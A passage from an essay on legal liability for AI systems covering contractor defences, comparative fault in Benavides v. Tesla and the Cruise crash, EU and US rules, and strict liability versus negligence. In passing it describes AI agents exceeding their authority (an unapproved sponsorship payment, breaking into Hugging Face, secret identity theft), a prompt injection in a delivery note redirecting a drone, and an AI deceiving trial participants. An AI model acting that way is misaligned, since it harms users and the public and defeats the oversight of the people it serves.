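A system trained to the customer's specification is harder to classify. Suppose the Army commissions its own vision model and requires it to detect at least 98% of the cables in a set of test pictures, while stopping for imaginary obstacles on no more than 1% of flights. A drone that stops more readily will hit fewer cables but make more false stops, so the Army has chosen a balance between the two. If the soldier argues that the drone should have been quicker to stop, she is disputing the Army's choice, and the developer has a strong defence. The defence is much weaker if she argues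 that the developer should have trained the model on pictures taken in low sun, because the specification didn't cover this and the developer could have added the pictures and still met both targets.

No official can approve in advance every rule that a model will learn, since even its developer does not know them all. The developer might argue that the Army approved the finished model when it accepted the test results. That argument could succeed if officials had studied the training data and seen how often the model failed in different kinds of light, because *Boyle* does not require the government to have written the design itself. But if an official had seen only one average score and signed a form, the approval would look like the rubber stamp Brennan described.

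The developer also has to show that the drone conformed to what the Army approved. If the developer retrained the model six months after the approval and sent the new version to every drone, the Army's approval of the old version may not cover the new one.

In the third case, the developer's engineers knew about the glare problem before delivery and nobody told the Army. The developer then loses the defence, even if it met every specification, unless the Army already knew about the problem. A vague warning might not be enough. If the engineers had measured a 30% failure rate in low sun, the Army would learn about as little from a note that "performance may vary in difficult light" as the Patriot crews learned from the warning against "very long run times" before the attack on Dhahran.

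The third condition, however, covers only dangers that the supplier actually knew about. A developer that never tested its model in low sun has nothing to disclose, so it could keep the defence. Scalia considered a stricter rule, under which a contractor that had played a real part in the design would have had to warn the government of the risks and tell it about safer alternatives. He rejected it partly because he did not want to discourage contractors from helping with designs. That concern is reasonable, but it leaves AI developers with a poor incentive to test, and AI depends heavily on testing. The Army can correct this by writing the tests into the contract. A developer that skipped a required low-sun test would then have broken its instructions, much as Fluor allegedly did.

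Even if the developer lost the contractor defence, the soldier would still have to prove that the design was defective or the developer was careless, and that this contributed to her injury.

### War crimes

Engineers and executives could in principle be prosecuted for helping to commit a war crime, but careless design would very rarely be enough. The International Criminal Court tries individuals, not companies, and its statute generally requires intent and knowledge. Someone who supplies the means for a crime is liable for assisting it only if they acted "for the purpose of facilitating" it. Some other courts have required only that the helper knew they were assisting a crime.

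In the best-known case about a supplier, a British military court in 1946 tried three members of a firm that had supplied Zyklon B, the poison gas used at Auschwitz. The court convicted the owner, Bruno Tesch, and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, after finding that they knew the gas was being used to kill people. Both were hanged. The court acquitted the firm's technician, who had no influence over the sales.

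By analogy, an executive might be at risk if she kept supplying and improving a targeting system after learning that the customer was deliberately using it to attack civilians. But an engineer who failed to foresee that the system would mistake a school for a barracks would not be at risk, no matter how negligent that failure was. Courts have not yet decided how much a developer would have to know about a particular attack.

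## Dividing fault among several parties

The argument for excusing developers relies heavily on the claim that someone or something else was the main cause of the failure. Outside special settings such as military contracting, most courts no longer have to identify the main cause of an injury, because they can divide the damages among everyone at fault.

### From all or nothing to percentages

English and American courts used to deny compensation to a victim whose own carelessness had contributed to the injury. In *Butterfield v Forrester* (1809), a man left a pole across part of a road, and another man, riding fast at dusk, hit it and fell. The court denied the rider compensation because he could have seen the pole if he had been careful. Judges later softened this rule by asking who had the last clear chance to avoid the accident, but one side still bore the whole loss. When several wrongdoers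 caused an injury, the victim could make one of them pay for all of it, and that wrongdoer usually could not make the others contribute.

Comparative fault replaces these rules by assigning each party a percentage of the fault. Britain adopted it by statute in 1945, and Florida's Supreme Court adopted it in 1973. The Florida court soon let careless defendants divide the cost among themselves too, because it saw "no equitable justification" for dividing fault only between claimant and defendant, as its opinion in *YH Investments, Inc. v. Godales* recounts. Four states and the District of Columbia still mostly follow the old rule for careless victims.

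A developer that is a minor cause of an injury now usually pays less, but still pays something. Under Florida's statute, which FindLaw reproduces, a victim who is more than 50% at fault for her own injury generally recovers nothing. No matching rule protects defendants, so a developer that is 1% at fault still owes something. But the claimant must first prove that the developer was careless or its product defective, and that this helped cause the injury. A superseding cause still ends the developer's liability completely.

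### Who pays the missing attacker's share

In the attack case, suppose the delivery company's control room saw a warning about false positioning signals but kept the drone flying, and the developer had left out a cheap check that would have detected the signals. A jury sets the pedestrian's damages at $1 million and assigns 60% of the fault to the attacker, 30% to the delivery company and 10% to the developer. The police never find the attacker.

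Under *several liability*, each party pays only its own share. Under *joint and several liability*, the pedestrian can collect the full $1 million from either company, which can then claim a contribution from the other. If the court divides the attacker's share between the companies in proportion to their fault, the delivery company ultimately pays three-quarters (30 ÷ 40) and the developer pays a quarter.

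| Rule | Delivery company pays | Developer pays | Pedestrian goes without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several, counting the attacker | $300,000 | $100,000 | $600,000 |
| Several, leaving the attacker out | $750,000 | $250,000 | $0 |
| Joint and several | $750,000 | $250,000 | $0 |
| Joint and several, delivery company bankrupt | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |

The developer's bill can therefore vary tenfold even though the jury's view of its conduct stays the same.

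A 1971 accident at Walt Disney World shows why joint and several liability became unpopular. A woman was driving a small car at an attraction when her fiancé rammed it from behind. The jury put 14% of the fault on her, 85% on him and 1% on Disney, and Disney had to pay 86% of her damages. Florida's Supreme Court upheld the judgment in 1987 and left any change to the legislature, which had already begun to limit the rule. RumbergerKirk's *Potential Exposure Under Florida’s Evolving Joint and Several Liability Landscape* describes further limits enacted in 1999, and Hawkins Parnell & Young's *How Settlement Credits Work* (2019) says the legislature largely abolished the rule in 2006.

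Florida juries can also assign fault to people who are not defendants. In *Fabre v. Marin*, a jury found that another driver and a passenger's husband, who was driving her and had not been sued, were equally at fault for her injuries. The Florida Supreme Court held that the other driver's side owed only half of the $350,000 awarded for her non-economic losses, such as pain.

An attacker is different, because Florida's statute does not cover actions based on an intentional tort (a deliberate wrong). In 1997 the state's Supreme Court applied this exception to a shooting in a shop's car park. The court thought it irrational to let a business that had neglected security reduce its liability by blaming the crime that security should have prevented. A Florida court would probably apply the same reasoning to the drone's developer, who would then pay $250,000.

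Other states compromise. California applies joint liability to economic losses such as medical bills, but several liability to pain and suffering. If $400,000 of the pedestrian's damages were economic, she could collect all of that and 10% of the remaining $600,000 from the developer, for a total of $460,000. Texas generally imposes joint liability only on a defendant more than 50% at fault, so being the main cause matters there, but only to how much a defendant pays.

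Several liability is fairer to a developer with a small share of the fault, but somebody still has to bear the attacker's share of the loss. It seems unfair to put that on the pedestrian, who did nothing wrong, when both companies were careless.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to pick it up. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously hurt.

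The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the evidence before trial. McGee was pressing the accelerator and driving at 62 miles per hour, although Autopilot's cruise control was limited to 45 on that road. He admitted he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet if he had looked up. He also knew the car was not self-driving. Tesla argued he was the only cause of the crash.

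The plaintiffs answered that Tesla had encouraged McGee's inattention and done too little to stop it. The car's manual restricted Autopilot's steering to highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers turn it on elsewhere, as it had in the Banner crash about eight weeks earlier. The plaintiffs' experts said Cadillac already used maps to keep its own system off unsuitable roads. McGee's car had also detected the stop sign, the parked Chevrolet and a pedestrian but had not sounded an alarm or braked.

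The case also involved Tesla's marketing. One commercial said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". The federal road safety regulator later criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that drivers were not in control. But there was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial, and he did not think remarks by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had affected his decision to buy the car. He did say he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes.

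The records of McGee's earlier driving are more damaging, because they concern what Tesla knew about this driver. In three months, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. Tesla could have made the lockout last longer, and one of the plaintiffs' experts suggested blocking a driver from Autopilot for a week after three lockouts.

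Tesla's best reply, on causation, was that drivers dropped their phones long before Autopilot existed. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have been using his phone without it. Judge Beth Bloom thought a jury should decide, citing a Florida ruling that an act need not be "the exclusive or even the primary cause" of an injury to be a proximate cause. So Tesla could not escape liability in Florida just by showing that McGee was the main cause.

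Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. The jury valued the losses of Benavides's parents at $59 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), and Angulo's at $70 million. Tesla's 33% share of the $129 million total came to about $42.6 million. McGee had settled separately, Fortune (2025) reports. His share would have been about $86 million, far more than most drivers could pay, and under several liability the plaintiffs cannot collect any shortfall from Tesla.

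The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter rather than to cover Tesla's share of the injuries. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects that the jury punished Tesla even though it found McGee primarily responsible. But a driver's recklessness does not make a company's conduct any better. The foundation's other argument, that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, is more relevant. In 2025 a Florida appeals court had ruled out punitive damages in the Banner case, which Tesla (2025) called "materially identical" on this point.

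The division of fault may still affect punitive damages, which Florida normally caps at three times compensatory damages. Tesla argued that the cap should be based on the compensatory damages it actually owes, which would make the cap about $128 million. A cap based on the full $129 million in compensatory damages would be $387 million, well above the jury's punitive award.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. In July, the Chamber and other business groups filed a brief warning that such verdicts turn manufacturers into insurers and discourage safety features (*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, 2026). Electrek reports that the Florida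 attorney general's office also backed Tesla, and that a state bill to limit this kind of liability died in committee in March.

One verdict does not show how juries will generally treat driver assistance. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the jury cleared Tesla in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking. *Benavides* was the first such case with a victim outside the car.

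### The Cruise robotaxi

A human driver also started the accident over which Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, lost its permits in California. On 2 October 2023, a Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the light and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked but ran over her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

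Cruise had a reasonable defence for the first contact, since its car had very little time to react, but a much weaker one for the dragging. Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the accident for Cruise's lawyers, concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating.

Courts separate injuries in a similar way in crashworthiness cases, but they disagree about whether the person who started the accident should share the cost of the added injury. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the dragging added $3 million of harm, and that a jury put 60% of the fault for the whole accident on the Nissan's driver, 10% on the pedestrian and 30% on Cruise. Under *D'Amario v. Ford*, a 2001 decision of Florida's Supreme Court, a maker in Cruise's position could owe the whole $3 million, because the court treated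 fault for the first collision separately. According to a note published by the Florida Senate, the legislature overruled that decision in 2011, and Florida juries must now consider the fault of everyone who contributed to the accident. Cruise would then owe 30% of the $3 million, or $900,000.

The older rule seems fairer for this accident, because the Cruise car had already stopped and the Nissan's driver could not influence whether it moved again. The newer rule does take into account that there would have been no dragging without the Nissan. No jury had to choose between the two rules, because Cruise reportedly settled with the pedestrian for at least $8 million. The accident also happened in California, which has its own rules.

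Cruise's conduct after the accident was a separate matter. The next day, its staff showed regulators video of the accident, but connection problems interrupted some showings and the staff did not mention the dragging. Cruise also left it out of a written report to the federal road safety regulator. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the federal regulator $1.5 million, and it paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had filed a false report. Lawyers Cruise hired blamed poor leadership and hostility toward regulators, but did not find that employees had set out to deceive the regulators.

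Cruise had to report accurately what its own car did, whatever the Nissan driver's share of the fault.

### Objections to dividing fault

Percentages suggest more precision than juries can achieve, and in *Benavides* each percentage point was worth $1.29 million in compensatory damages. McGee looked away for a few seconds, while Tesla made design decisions over several years, and no common unit measures both. The American Law Institute tells juries to consider how risky each party's conduct was, what each party knew and how strongly the conduct was connected to the harm, but it doesn't tell them how to combine these into a number. Strict liability makes this harder, because the jury may have to compare a person's carelessness with a product's defect.

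Juries can be unsure how to divide fault, but all-or-nothing rules make that uncertainty matter more. If a jury assigns the developer 40% of the fault instead of 30%, the developer pays a third more. If the jury had to hold the developer responsible for everything or nothing, a similar doubt could determine whether the developer pays the whole award or none of it.

Juries may also favour victims over rich companies. In experiments published in 1996, the psychologist Robert MacCoun found that people awarded more against a company than against a wealthy individual who had done the same thing, while an individual's wealth made little difference. The jury in *Benavides* gave the driver two-thirds of the fault, so the split does not look especially biased, but bias could also affect the total award. According to Tesla, Angulo's lawyers asked for $54 million and the jury awarded $70 million. Hanson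 Bridgett reports that the judge told jurors to consider Tesla's financial resources when setting punitive damages. Those resources are relevant to punishment, because a small fine would not deter a large company, but the same jurors also decided the percentages of fault and the compensation. Courts can reduce this risk by having punitive damages decided in a separate stage.

Contracts can undo a jury's division of damages. The drone's developer might require the delivery company to reimburse any damages the developer has to pay, a promise called an indemnity. The pedestrian never signed the contract, so she can still sue the developer and collect $250,000. The delivery company then repays the developer and so ends up paying all of the damages.

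A contract that requires the delivery company to repay the developer for accident claims can be reasonable if the company negotiated a lower price in return and can prevent accidents more cheaply. It is less reasonable if a small deployer must accept standard terms and cannot inspect or change the software. The developer then has less reason to add the missing check, much as a moral crumple zone protects a system's makers from blame. The developer still has some reason to add it, because a bankrupt delivery company cannot repay the developer. Some AI companies have instead taken on costs themselves by promising to cover business customers against certain copyright claims.

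### Sorting AI agents' mistakes by interaction

AI agents make it harder to divide fault because a user may give one short instruction and the agent may then take dozens of steps. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes that courts identify the step that caused the harm and ask how it relates to what the user wanted. There are three possibilities:

- **Pure tool use.** The user controls each step, and ordinary rules on defects and warnings apply.
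- **Collaborative planning.** The user sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, or the agent gives advice and the user acts on it.
- **Autonomous drift.** The agent pursues a goal that the user never gave it. The developer is strictly liable for a design that allowed this.

In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The payment was a means to his goal, so this was collaboration, not drift. Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, whose client is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. The developer or deployer might therefore be liable for letting the agent commit him to the sponsorship without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. If the man had knowingly given the agent unlimited authority to pay, he could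 share the fault.

A different rule applies when people act on an agent's advice. If a legal research tool presents invented cases as real and hides its uncertainty, its developer may be liable. If the tool clearly tells lawyers to check the citations and they don't, most of the fault is theirs.

The proposal gives courts useful questions about who approved what, but no way to assign each party a percentage of fault. Its analogies also need more support. Unlike a careless human contractor, an AI agent cannot pay for the harm it causes, so making the developer pay instead is a policy choice that the law on contractors does not settle.

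Yao relies mainly on a detailed log of instructions, actions and approvals, which the developer or deployer usually controls. He recommends that courts treat missing or selective logs as evidence against whoever controlled them. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* accused Tesla of withholding or destroying data from McGee's car. According to Tesla, the judge found no bad faith, but the dispute shows how much an injured person may depend on the defendant's records.

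The most serious gap concerns attackers, who appear in none of Yao's four main examples. Suppose a customer hides an instruction in a delivery note, and it causes the agent that plans the drones' routes to send a drone into a crowd. The delivery company never gave the agent that goal, so Yao's test seems to classify the step as drift and make the developer strictly liable, as it would without an attack. That may be a good rule for compensating the people in the crowd, but a court dividing fault would also need to consider the attacker, the developer's defences and how much access the delivery company had given the agent.

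## The duties developers could be asked to bear

Courts divide fault only after an accident, but legislators, regulators and large customers can tell developers beforehand what to do about careless operators, attackers and unfamiliar conditions. Some have begun to do so.

### Seven duties, from design to compensation

Here are the main candidates, in the order they would arise for the developer of the delivery drone:

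| Duty | Example | Outside cause it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design for foreseeable error and attack | A lock against take-off in high wind; a check for false positioning signals | Operators and attackers | Parts, engineering time, some safe flights refused |
| Test in realistic and hostile conditions | Flights in low sun; staff who try to spoof the drone | All three | Testers' time and a later launch |
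| State and enforce limits | A list of approved districts built into the software | Operators and conditions | Lost sales elsewhere |
| Monitor and repair after release | Reading flight logs and sending updates | All three, especially new attacks | A permanent team; less privacy for customers |
| Keep records | A flight recorder that nobody can quietly edit | None directly, but it shows which one was at work | Storage, and evidence for plaintiffs |
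| Report incidents | Telling regulators about a new spoofing method | Attacks and conditions that could recur | Embarrassment, lawsuits, tips for attackers |
| Compensate | Paying the pedestrian, or buying insurance that does | All three, after the event | Premiums and higher prices |

Monitoring costs nearly the same for a small fleet as for a large one. A hypothetical team costing $2 million a year would add $200 a year to the cost of each drone in a fleet of 10,000, but only $2 in a fleet of a million. This duty would burden small developers most, and a legislator might reasonably ask less of them. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot monitor or repair the copies, so it would have to do more before release.

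When a developer reports failures, the reports mostly benefit other people. If a thief finds a new way to spoof one company's drones, a prompt report could protect its rivals' customers. Other thieves could also learn the method from the report, so the developer may need to tell regulators and other makers before it tells the public.

A large company can fail at all of these duties if nobody in particular has to carry them out. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models is meant to prevent this. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), companies that sign it must decide who is responsible for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and must give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

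### What European law requires

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the product liability directive of 1985. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, so drones in service by then stay under the 1985 directive.

Under Article 7, courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, any ability to keep learning after sale, and safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements. A drone that is easy to spoof may therefore be defective even if nobody has attacked it.

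Of the laws discussed here, Article 13 most directly rejects the argument for excusing developers. A court may reduce what a manufacturer owes the victim only because of the victim's own fault, not because someone else's act or omission also helped cause the damage. In the attack case, if the missing check made the drone defective, the pedestrian could collect all her compensation from the developer, even if a jury dividing fault would have assigned it only 10%. She could do the same in the operator case if the missing wind lock was a defect. As under joint and several liability, the developer bears the risk that the police never find the attacker.

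Article 11 gives developers a reason to keep repairing their products. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. That defence fails if the defect lay in software under the manufacturer's control, or in the lack of an update that the product needed to stay safe. The directive does not require developers to send updates, but a developer that learned of a new spoofing method and left its drones unprotected could be liable for a resulting crash.

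The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. A court can order a developer to hand over relevant evidence and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. The court must also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

The directive has two large gaps. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand must pay for injuries to people even without proof of fault, but not for money the agent loses. The man whose agent signed him up for a costly sponsorship in Davos would therefore have no claim. The directive also does not cover harm from a model that its developer is still testing privately, as OpenAI was when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

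A separate AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to sue over carelessness, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers disagree about reviving it. One Green member complained, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses renewed calls for such a law with a member of the European Parliament and notes that recent incidents have intensified the debate over harm during testing.

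The EU's AI Act imposes duties that apply before any harm occurs, and regulators enforce them with fines. Its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, cover every duty in the table except compensation. Article 15, the most relevant to outside causes, requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those arising from their surroundings or users. They must also resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour, for example with corrupted training data or altered inputs. Other articles require developers to plan for foreseeable misuse, build in logging, monitor systems after sale, and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days.

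Most of this is not yet in force. National and EU authorities began enforcing the Act and new transparency rules on 2 August 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). But a new regulation has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and to August 2028 for others (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). The delay also affects victims, because the liability directive requires courts to presume a product is defective when it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm they suffered. The Act does not cover purely military systems, and it leaves most rules for drones to aviation law.

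### What American law requires

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A developer can still argue that it did not cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that an operator or attacker was at fault.

California and New York have also passed laws that require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

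The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomy in weapons, includes human error, jamming, spoofing, cyberattacks and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" in its definition of a failure. The Pentagon therefore expects a weapon's designers to plan for operator mistakes, adversaries and unexpected conditions. Officials must make sure testing is realistic and the weapon works against opponents who adapt. The weapon's controls must be easy for trained operators to understand. If the weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request further instructions.

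These are demanding standards, and the Patriot would probably have failed several of them. But the directive binds the Defense Department, so a contractor must meet the standards only if its contract says so. The directive gives injured people no right to sue. It also covers only weapon systems, so it probably would not apply to software that suggests targets, like the software in use before the strike on Minab.

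In September 2026 a bipartisan group of senators proposed going much further. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that they want makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability for misuse, so that companies do more to prevent cyberattacks by rogue agents. Criminal liability would be a large step because prosecutors normally have to prove more than ordinary carelessness.

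### The case for strict liability and the case for negligence

Two law professors, Gabriel Weil and Keith Porcaro, think that careful developers should sometimes pay too. Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) starts from the economics of pollution. A developer that keeps the profits from a risky system while strangers bear some of the risk will take too many risks. Customers can put pressure on the developer by switching to a safer rival, but strangers injured by the system have no such influence.

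Weil also thinks negligence law is too narrow. He observes in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) that when an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough. He expects courts to ask only whether an AI company followed established safety practices, which would give the company little reason to invent better ones.

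*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) compares advanced models to dynamite. A blasting company pays for damage from flying debris however careful it was, because care cannot remove the danger. Porcaro would likewise make the company hosting a model and the person using it jointly liable for the harm it does. He concedes that courts have traditionally reserved liability without fault for activities that threaten physical harm, whereas rogue AI agents have mostly broken into computers.

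In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) instead defends negligence as the main rule for foundation models. One of his strongest arguments is that negligence covers more conduct than product liability, which generally requires a sale or other distribution. A company can also be negligent when it tests a model internally or lets somebody steal it. He also disputes Weil's account of the law. Courts have held that a drug company can be negligent simply for selling a drug that is too dangerous for anyone to take, and a court could treat the release of a dangerous model the same way.

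Ramakrishnan is most persuasive on misuse. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay, although it had only built a model that teaches well. To avoid this liability, the developer might make the model refuse many harmless questions, such as what dose of a common medicine is safe.

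Weil answers that governments should reward useful AI with grants and tax credits instead of letting developers impose risks on other people. But as Ramakrishnan replies, a general subsidy would not change a developer's decision about whether to answer a particular question, because the developer loses very little by refusing and might be sued for answering.

The two sides are closer on misuse than their labels suggest. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill that would make a developer pay without proof of carelessness, but only under two conditions. The AI must have done something that would be a legal wrong if a person did it, and neither the user nor any company that adapted the model can have intended it or been able to foresee it. In his example, a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and it secretly decides to steal people's identities. The rule would not apply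 if the user had asked for help with identity theft. The bill also might not help the pedestrian in the attack case, because if a careful human pilot would have trusted the false signals too, the drone did nothing that would be a legal wrong if a person did it.

Weil's best argument for strict liability is that it spares victims from having to work out what a careful developer would have done. Most of the information they would need is inside the company. Without strict liability, the victims in the identity theft example would have to name a specific precaution that would have prevented the theft, and they may not be able to identify one.

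Ramakrishnan would solve this with a malfunction rule. If a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, such as encouraging a user to kill himself, a jury could infer that the developer was careless without further evidence. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. The law professor Anat Lior similarly told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault without examining the car's software.

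The malfunction rule works well when a defect is the only plausible explanation for the system's behaviour, as when a drone hits a wall in clear weather. It would help much less when an outside cause could also explain the accident. If somebody was feeding the drone false signals, it may have worked as well as any drone could, and the pedestrian would again need experts to show that a better design was possible. Europe's presumption for obvious malfunctions has the same weakness.

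Requiring proof of carelessness does benefit the public in one way, by giving plaintiffs a reason to look for it. Adam Raine's family, who are suing OpenAI over his suicide, allege that the company cut months of planned safety testing to a week so it could launch before Google. If they could win without showing fault, they would have less reason to investigate. Ramakrishnan still prefers his malfunction rule, partly because he thinks it is wrong to make an injured family pay for an investigation that mainly benefits the public.

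### Harm too large to pay for

A company cannot lose more than it owns, so the threat of a huge bill may not make it much more careful. Ramakrishnan gives an example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of damage. It can choose between three safety programmes. The last three columns of this table follow from his numbers, on the assumption that the developer cares only about money:

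| Programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to the public | Developer's expected loss if strictly liable | Developer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

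Under strict liability, the developer would choose the basic programme, although the comprehensive one is much better for everyone else. Under negligence, a developer that takes enough care owes nothing. If courts required the advanced programme, the developer would choose it, because it would cost $50 million, compared with $60 million for the basic one including liability. But if courts required the comprehensive programme, the developer would still save money by choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy. On these numbers, negligence helps but does not solve the problem, and Ramakrishnan concludes that regulators need to act before harm occurs.

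Weil would make developers pay for the risk of catastrophe after a near miss, while they still have the money. Suppose an AI system running a clinical trial deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Weil would divide that $2 billion among the participants as punitive damages, giving each $20 million on top of the $100,000.

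The punitive award in this example is 200 times the compensation. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and Weil acknowledges that current law is a serious obstacle. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of something that never happened. Weil answers that regulators must make similar guesses with less evidence, since they act before any system has failed. His approach also works only if near misses happen, and he accepts that some dangerous systems may give no warning.

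Compulsory insurance avoids that difficulty. Weil would require more cover for more capable models, and a developer that could not find an insurer or enough capital of its own could not release its model. An insurer covering the full $200 billion would have to charge at least $4 billion without a safety programme but only about $200 million with the comprehensive one, so the developer would choose the safest option. However, insurers may not be willing to take on $200 billion of risk. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, adds that broad strict liability would duplicate cover that many people already have and raise the total cost of insurance, perhaps by more than the added safety is worth to them.

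The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a campaign group's model bill, would apply strict liability only when a frontier model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures 500, destroys $1 billion of property or badly disrupts critical infrastructure. It would cancel contracts that make customers repay the developer. The high thresholds protect ordinary uses of AI, but strict liability is weakest for disasters this large because they are the most likely to bankrupt the developer. The group's summary mentions no insurance requirement. The bill also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and developers keep finding ways to train capable models with fewer.

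Using different liability rules for different harms seems more sensible than applying one rule to all of AI, and Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue for such a mixture in *Untangling AI Liability*. Strict liability suits a drone that falls on a bystander, because she gets no benefit from the flight and the maker can insure against such accidents. Negligence suits a general-purpose model that a criminal misuses. For some harms, a public fund may work better than either. ARI's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) considers no-fault schemes that would quickly pay people harmed by AI agents, as the United States has done for vaccine injuries since the 1980s.

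### Whether liability discourages developers from looking

Ramakrishnan's most troubling argument is that both negligence and strict liability could give a selfish developer a reason not to test its models for dangers. Testing creates documents that plaintiffs can use against the developer, and if the tests find a danger and the developer releases the model anyway, a jury may add punitive damages. This matters more for AI than for most products because outsiders depend heavily on developers to discover the risks.

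Liability can even favour a more dangerous way of releasing a model. A company that runs a model on its own servers may have logs showing that an attacker used it. If the company instead publishes the model for anyone to download, victims may never be able to prove which model the attacker used. Under a negligence rule, the company at least has to worry that a jury will find the decision to publish careless.

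*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) is more hopeful, drawing on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that thorough documentation reduces the liability of responsible developers. Both arguments can be right about different companies. A developer that expects good results wants a record of its tests, while one that suspects a serious problem has reason to avoid creating a record. The law therefore has to penalize developers for not investigating. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages when a developer injures someone after failing to investigate or disclose that kind of harm, or after failing to hire independent investigators. Directors who had not hired such investigators could be personally liable after a catastrophe.

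### Accident investigators for AI

Another way to encourage candour is to have someone other than a court find out what went wrong, as the armed forces do with their safety investigations. AI companies have started to give outsiders access, but on terms the companies negotiate themselves.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, the nonprofit that examined the Hugging Face attack, would have access similar to that of Anthropic employees. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish. OpenAI then announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes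 independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

The NTSB can investigate a crash without the airline's agreement. Federal law lets its investigators enter the site, take the wreckage, inspect records and subpoena documents and witnesses. The board relies on manufacturers' engineers for technical help, but manufacturers cannot send lawyers to represent them in the investigation. The board alone decides the probable cause, but its weakness is that it cannot make anyone follow its recommendations.

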